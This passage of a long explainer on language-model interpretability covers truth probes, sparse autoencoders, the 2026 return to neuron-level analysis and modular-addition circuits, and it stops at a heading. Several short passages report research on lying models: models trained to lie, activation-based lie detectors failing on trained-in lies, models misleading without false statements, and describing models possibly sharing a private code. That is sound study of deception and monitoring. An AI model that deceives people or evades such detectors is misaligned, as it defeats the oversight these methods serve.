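Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from *t*_G, with corrections for negation and sentence length, and compared it with the two older methods. They trained all three on data that included negated statements.

| Test | New classifier | Logistic regression | Consistency search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
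| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Logistic regression did just as well on new topics, so including negated statements in the training data was enough to handle negation. The formula explains the failure, but the new classifier's advantage was mainly in the role-play, where the model played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The 95 per cent figure covers the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers had judged unambiguously dishonest or honest. The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give a similar figure of 93.8 per cent.

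Later tests of lie detection have been less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, researchers trained 13 models to lie and checked that each model's written reasoning showed it believed the opposite of what it said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but every detector based on activations did much worse on lies instilled by training. A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models do this reliably, and there is no obvious reason why a probe for falsehood would detect it.

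### What the probe reads and what the answer depends on

Good classification shows that truth, or something close to it, is decodable. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark added *θ* to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scaled *θ* so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. In their measure of the effect, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones.

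Both directions came from statements about cities and were tested on statements about Spanish translations, which the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones, while the logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The scores were closer in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.81 and 0.95 for difference of means and 0.61 and 1.00 for logistic regression. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction affects the output.

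In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth direction into parts. They computed the direction, *t*_G, at layer 20 of Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Used as a probe, the direction scored the true statement higher in 98 per cent of random pairs of one true and one false statement.

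To split the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked these features in two ways. One ranking used the overlap between the probe's direction *w* and the feature's direction *d*, measured by |*w* · *d*|. The other used how much a small change in the feature would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

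The two rankings had little in common. Their top 100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200. By chance, two lists of 100 would share fewer than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activations, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from garbled output.

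A comparison over five random samples of statements also measured how much each removal changed the probe's own score. Each set below has 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by overlap with the probe and by how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
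| Top of the sensitivity list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features at the top of the probe's list moved the probe's score three times as far as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. Unlike the probe's list, the set in the first row accounts for how strongly each feature fires, and it changed nearly three times as many answers. The probe contains useful information about what drives the output, but its weights alone don't reveal it.

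Removing the whole direction *t*_G changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction affects the model's output. Removing the 54 shared features changed 27 per cent, perhaps because it also removed the parts of those features that do not lie along *t*_G. Marks and Tegmark found larger effects in LLaMA-2, but they made true statements look false, whereas removing a direction only makes them look neutral.

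There are several reasons for caution. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. The model's answers also corresponded only loosely to the truth. In one test of 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times before any intervention and was right 40 per cent of the time, though perfect deception would have made it wrong every time. Removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell to 33 per cent. The shared features therefore push the model towards saying "True", but this does not show that they make it honest.

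The study covers one model, one layer and one task. An attempt to repeat the analysis on a probe for cheating in computer code failed at the first step, because the autoencoder's features preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's signal. Even so, one clear case seems enough to show that a probe can give most weight to features that have little effect on the output.

### Which concept the examples pick out

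A direction that passes every test so far still needs a name, and the examples that produced it may fit several. Räz argues that this is a problem for all the usual methods of finding concepts. A set of examples covers only part of a concept's extension (the things that fall under it), and many concepts with different meanings can include the same examples. When a person sees an aeroplane in a picture, for instance, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at things never fully settles what a word refers to.

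Räz wrote about this problem in image networks, but truth is an even better example of it. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the labels in the usual data sets as well as truth does, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and commonly believed. Consistency search has the same problem. For a well-known fact, most people believe either the statement or its negation but not both, so "most people believe this" satisfies the same formula as truth.

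The direction may represent what people widely believe, or what is likely to be written, rather than truth. Both alternatives are worth testing properly, and the table shows which statements can distinguish them from truth.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
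| Bats are blind. | no | yes | yes |

The third row reflects how the largest LLaMA-2 model continues "The city of Paris is not in", giving "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark used such cases to test whether truth probes detect likely text instead of truth. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the model's probability for the text was −0.89, so a probe for likely text should get most of them wrong. They trained such a probe on 10,000 passages unrelated to facts, each ending in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. It did worse than chance on sets like this one, while probes trained on statements and their negations did well.

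This rules out likely text as an explanation of what those probes decode, but not fully as an explanation of the intervention's effect. When used to make the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true, the direction from the likely-text passages scored 0.70, not far below the 0.85 of the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark intervened only on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Repeating the intervention on the negated statements would separate truth from probability much better.

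Experiments so far haven't ruled out that truth directions represent what is widely believed rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements to be sure that the model would know the answers, and they accept that such statements can't separate truth from common belief. There is also reason to expect models to mix the two. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The network first memorised individual facts and then, much later, learned a direction that separated true from false, which helped it predict what came next. They found a similar pattern in full-sized models. If truth directions arise this way, a mistake that most careful writers share would probably fall on the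 true side of the direction.

Räz suggests two remedies. One is to check whether several independent methods find the same concept. This helps against the quirks of any one method, but difference of means, logistic regression and consistency search all have the same ambiguity if researchers run them on the same statements. The other is to use synthetic data in which researchers label the intermediate concepts as well as the final answer. For truth, they would label each statement separately for whether it is true, widely believed, easy to verify and likely to appear in text, and include enough statements for which these labels differ.

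More varied data help for the same reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a truth probe on more than 40 data sets and found that adding different kinds of data improved its results on new tasks more than adding more of the same kind. A probe with two labels must also classify statements that are neither true nor false, such as "France is hexagonal", as one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, changed which statements were labeled true and measured how far the probe's boundary moved in sixteen models. Relabeling statements about things unfamiliar to the model moved the boundary most, so a probe is least reliable on such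 statements.

Common misconceptions are still the most useful test, but they are difficult to test with. A model that has picked up the misconception itself will treat "Bats are blind" as true, so a high score on the direction could mean that the direction represents either truth or common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a condition from Harding (2023) that a state represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it. The high score is an error if the direction represents truth, but correct if it represents what people believe. To distinguish the two, researchers would need misconceptions that the model reliably corrects when asked, and would then check whether the direction's scores match the model's corrections or the popular beliefs.

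## Concepts found without labels: sparse features and single neurons

The Othello probes and the truth probes start from a concept that a researcher chose in advance, so they cannot find one that nobody thought to look for. The alternative is to split the activations into small parts and then work out what each part stands for. In the early 2020s many researchers gave up on neurons, the seemingly obvious parts to use, in favour of features that a second network learns, but several groups went back to neurons in 2026.

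### Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the result at each word. The neurons discussed in this section are the MLP's hidden units. The heads and the MLP both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to this sum, multiplied by its activation.

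Some neurons respond to things with nothing obvious in common. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, one neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An engineer who mistook that neuron for the model's concept of Korean and switched it off would also disturb how the model handles citations.

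*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, cites two measurements from 2023 that made neurons look uninterpretable. When Anthropic rated the neurons of that small language model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, then predicted the neuron's activation on each word from the description alone. A neuron counted as interpretable if the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations.

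Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it has several unrelated triggers. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two are different. For example, in a layer with two neurons, concept A might raise both neurons, while concept B raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both concepts. But the concepts' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, and the layer represents only two concepts in two dimensions, so there is no superposition.

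### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three concepts and a layer with two units. Give each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A concept's reading is how far the layer's activation vector extends along that concept's direction. If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The readings for B and C are interference, which is unavoidable because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. Because both are negative, a threshold at zero, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

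| Concepts present | Readings for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, and B at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method becomes less accurate as more concepts occur together. When two are present at full strength, it identifies both but halves their values. It can miss a weak concept that occurs with a strong one, and all three together cancel out. These errors matter less when the concepts are rare. If each concept is independently present in half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so storing a third concept is well worth the errors.

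*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the general form of this toy model:

*x* = *Wf*, *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*)

Here *f* lists the strengths of the concepts, the columns of *W* are their directions, *x* is the activation vector, ReLU is the threshold at zero, and *b* shifts the threshold (it is 0 in the example). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind and found that the networks arranged concepts in triangles like this one, and in opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedrons. They thought it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

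Larger layers have room for far more concepts. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so one active concept disturbs the reading of another by about 0.02 instead of 0.5. Even a hundred active concepts would disturb it by only about 0.2 if the signs of their errors were random. The threshold still matters because, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a purely linear read-out without one needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of concepts present at once if it is to work for every combination.

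### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

In the toy case we know the three directions. In a real network we have only the activation vectors and must guess both the directions and which of them are present. A sparse autoencoder makes this guess by learning to rewrite each vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a long list, its dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*

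The first line, the encoder, turns the activation vector into a strength for each feature. The second, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of *W*_dec, and adds the results to get a reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Each column of *W*_dec must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long.

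The toy case shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary with the three true directions can describe each concept with one feature at strength 1. A dictionary with the two axes and their opposites can also reconstruct the concepts perfectly, but it needs two features for B, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and similarly for C. If the three concepts are equally common and occur alone, the average total strength is 1 for the first dictionary and 1.24 for the second, so the penalty steers training toward the true directions. The penalty also makes features weaker than they should be. With *λ* = 0.2, the best strength for a concept whose true strength is 1 is 0.9, because reducing it slightly lowers the second term more than it raises the first. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a set number of the strongest features.

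After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and names the feature. The autoencoder needs no labels, but the names are still guesses that have to pass the same tests as a probe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early paper on the method, reported that its learned features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

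### Features in two versions of Claude

The best-known dictionary comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., May 2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per word, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

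One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other features fired on bugs in computer code, on flattery and on deception. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron correlated with the feature above 0.3, so most features did not simply duplicate single neurons.

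The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related method. Its dictionary predicts what the MLPs add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing a layer's activations, which makes it easier to follow how one feature affects the next. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer.

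They then changed the three parts separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms produced a synonym in each language. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the word for "cold", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. A feature that fired in only one language might track a word rather than the concept of smallness. Because "small", "petit" and "小" have no surface form in common, comparing across these languages is a direct test of whether a feature is abstract.

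A broader comparison used paragraphs and their translations. It counted the features active in both versions as a share of those active in either. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

### What the critics measured

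If a dictionary has captured a model's concepts, its features should be good at detecting those concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets. They included hard conditions where a good dictionary should help, such as few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The probes built on features did better on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

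In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods of detecting a concept by how often each scores a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, where guessing gives 0.5. The difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used for truth averaged 0.942, and a dictionary feature whose name matched the concept averaged 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the average rose to 0.917. So most of the shortfall came from misleading names rather than the features themselves, but finding the better features required labelled examples.

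Reconstruction is another weak point. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's output replaces the original activations in one layer, the language model typically predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate concerns the autoencoders of 2024, but it shows how much a reconstruction can miss and still score well on the usual measures.

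I think the comparisons with random baselines are the most damaging evidence, because they undermine the scores that made the features look good.

 

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network still produces similar activations for similar inputs, as the untrained Othello network did, so a dictionary can pick up patterns in the text even though the network has learned nothing.

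Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead fixed parts of the autoencoder, such as the feature directions, at random values and compared the result with a fully trained one. The random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well for changing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known directions, trained autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the true directions.

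Different training runs also give different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Both dictionaries could be right if the model has far more concepts than either has room for. But then neither lists all of the model's concepts, and an engineer who wants to remove a concept will change different activations depending on which run supplied the feature.

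### Why the activations don't settle the concepts

Better training would not remove all of this disagreement. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that activations alone do not determine the concepts behind them. In their smallest example, a network has only two possible states, *u* and *v*, and each occurs half the time. Here are two explanations:

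| Concept | How often it is present | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1/2 | always *u* |
| d | 1/2 | always *v* |
| | | |
| a | 3/4 | *u* two times in three, otherwise *v* |
| b | 1/4 | always *v* |

With a and b, the state *u* occurs 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, the same as with c and d. No amount of data can decide between the two explanations, even though *v* always indicates d under the second and is equally likely to indicate a or b under the first. Räz's worry about truth and other concepts was that one set of examples fits several names, but here the data don't determine even the unnamed parts.

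Activations determine a unique set of concepts only under certain assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar derive a classic result for sparse dictionaries, which assumes that each activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, that at most *s* concepts are present at once, and that in any set of 2*s* directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. With unlimited data, the concepts are then unique apart from their order and scale.

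The three directions at 120 degrees meet these conditions if only one concept is ever present, since no two of them lie on the same line. The guarantee fails if two concepts can be present together, because A and B together give the vector (0.5, 0.87), which C also gives at a strength of −1. Ruling out negative strengths would remove this ambiguity but would add another assumption about the concepts. Ordinary autoencoders don't enforce the condition on sets of directions, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

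Concepts also form hierarchies, which the sparsity penalty distorts. Every owl is a bird, so a faithful dictionary would activate both "bird" and "owl" for an owl, with a total strength of 2 if each has strength 1. If the two directions are at right angles, a single feature that points halfway between them produces the same vector at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Training therefore favours an "owl" feature that absorbs the bird part and a "bird" feature that fires on sparrows and ducks but not on owls. A person who reads the passages that activate the second feature will probably name it "bird" and not notice that it excludes owls. Other concepts, such as days of the week, need more than one direction, so a dictionary of single directions can only represent them in pieces.

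### The return to neurons in 2026

These problems made neurons worth reconsidering, since finding them doesn't require training a second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a language model needs for subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should score "does" above "do". They ranked the neurons by their effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top ones active, and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons active preserved almost all of the difference, and setting those 200 to their averages instead removed almost all of it; dictionary features did no better.

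Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries partly because they used the numbers in the MLP's output vector as neurons, and each of those numbers mixes the contributions of all the hidden units. Using the hidden units instead made the necessary set about a hundred times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This open model divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each word. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what made each neuron fire and what later neurons did with the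 result. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although the team accepts that some are truly polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Where the neuron fired strongly, replacing its real activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion words and word fragments.

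In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic Fellows programme, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. It would look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

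They turned a neuron's output vector into words using the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to one layer's activations would affect the words the model is likely to produce, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that this average can be noisy. The figure of 1 per cent therefore depends partly on how well the lens works.

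Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to seemingly unrelated things. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He thinks many odd combinations develop gradually as a neuron trains. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well have called its triggers unrelated.

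### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles, each with one main function. The estimate is far higher than the 1.7 per cent reported in 2023, but the studies measured different things.

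| Study | What had to hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A description predicts the activation on each word, with a correlation of at least 0.7 | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata | One sign of the activation has one main job | about 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | A description separates passages that make the neuron fire from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | The neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% of cases or fewer |

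The OpenAI score is by far the hardest to do well on, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" can identify the right passages but fail to predict whether the activation will be 2 or 5 on a given word. Even a judge with 95 per cent accuracy can be wrong about most of the passages it flags. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages in every thousand, and only about one flag in 50 will be right. Shone and Dunlap's result is compatible with a neuron that serves ten unrelated functions, provided that it serves only one at a time.

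Results also depend on the choice of threshold. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent, where their descriptions are also most accurate. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly tied to one concept respond to others, but that the activations for different concepts fall into ranges with little overlap. A single description of such a neuron would miss this, and *NeuronScope* (2026) identifies the same fault in earlier automated descriptions generally.

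Definitions and thresholds probably explain a large part of the gap, but not all of it. The models differ, the tools for describing neurons are much better, and neither the removal experiments nor the agreement results depend on what counts as a single concept. To separate these causes, someone would have to apply the 2023 score to a current model, once with the old tools and once with the new ones.

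The removal result depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire left untouched one expert that is active for every word. If that expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. The same post reports tests of 23 open models with the same permitted rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number per word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

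The best reply from defenders of learned features is that they give a shorter description. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can follow 286,000 of them at once, whereas the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet described a layer with fewer than 300 features. The comparison overstates this advantage, because the dictionary covered only one layer and lost up to 35 per cent of the variation. Neurons also face one of the same criticisms as features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Anthropic hasn't abandoned dictionaries, since Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, were still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June.

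It is also unclear whether the neurons stay clean on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These inputs matter more than ordinary text for safety work because they are the most likely to produce unexpected behaviour.

The 2026 studies are also consistent with part of an earlier philosophical conclusion. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concluded that networks probably don't represent human concepts in single units. He held that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it removes the concept's role in the network's predictions. His evidence came mainly from image networks. In one of them, up to 37 units responded to aeroplanes,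 and in a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average.

The new results weaken his case on the first condition much more than on the second. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons are generally related to the fact. A neuron can therefore have one clear meaning without being the only place the model stores it. A knowledge base has a single entry for "Bird" that can be deleted, but a language model may use hundreds of neurons to represent the concept.

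Clean neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream either. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, all writing to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so even if each neuron stood for one concept, the concepts would overlap in the stream. Cammarata's argument is strongest against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is only one possible form of superposition.

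### Models that describe activations in words

Features and neurons both give a researcher a long list of parts to name. A newer approach is to train a language model to describe a whole activation vector. The researcher takes the vector from one model, inserts it into a second model's input in place of a word's vector, and asks the second model a question about it in English. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model on such questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues extended this to a wider range of questions in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

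A fluent answer is weak evidence that the describing model read a concept from the activations. Given the activations from "The owl swooped on a vole", it might answer "a bird of prey hunting". It could have read a concept of predation from the activations, or it could have recovered the word "owl" and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. One control is to give a model the original text without the activations and check whether it answers just as well. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a model given only the text did well on common tests of such methods, so those tests could not show that the descriptions revealed anything about the internal state of the model being described.

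Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to check a description of an activation vector without knowing the correct answer. One model writes the description, and another reconstructs the vector from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text serves the same purpose as the feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder. A vague description should give a poor reconstruction. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that readers understand the description correctly, because the two models could use some phrases as a private code. Paraphrasing the description before reconstruction tests for this, since a paraphrase should keep the meaning but break the code.

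Interventions can test a description's content more directly. If a description mentions an owl, a researcher can change "owl" to "trout", rebuild the vector from the edited text, put it back into the original model and check whether the model goes on to write about fish. Another test uses a model trained to keep a secret word. The word appears nowhere in the prompt, so a correct answer cannot come from the prompt's text. Karvonen and colleagues found that their describing models could often recover such hidden information, even without training on activations from models altered in this way. This test works only for secrets that the researchers planted themselves.

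## Numbers and dates stored as circles and curves

A single direction works well for representing a concept that varies in degree, such as flattery. It works less well for the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. The first detailed account of how a network computes with a cyclic concept came from small networks trained on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, with the count returning to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus.

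### Adding by turning a circle

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks such as arithmetic often fitted their training examples perfectly and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. They called this grokking. That year, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that the networks that generalised in modular addition had arranged the numbers in circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out how one such network uses its circles, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

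On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. This matches ordinary arithmetic, since 8 + 7 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. A full turn returns to the same position, so adding the angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

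Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network with a modulus of 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. To find its representation, they examined the table that gives each number from 0 to 112 a vector of 128 entries. The values at any one position in these vectors, taken in order from 0 to 112, form a sequence of 113 values. Fourier analysis rewrites this sequence as a sum of waves, where the wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles over the sequence. A table of random values would contain all 56 possible frequencies in similar amounts. The trained table contained only six in substantial amounts, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

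A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency give the two coordinates of a point on a circle. The network therefore places each number *a* on five circles, at the angle *wa* on each, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add two angles using only their coordinates, it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

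On the 12-hour clock, 8 has the coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and 7 has (−0.87, −0.5). The first identity gives 0 and the second gives 1, and (0, 1) is the point at 90 degrees. A third identity turns the result into a score for each possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. Adding up the scores from several circles therefore gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any wrong one.

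Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, reducing the loss by 70 per cent. They also found the circles formed gradually, well before the network's answers to new sums improved. For thousands of rounds of training, anyone who tested only its answers would have concluded that it had only memorised the examples.

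### The clock and the pizza

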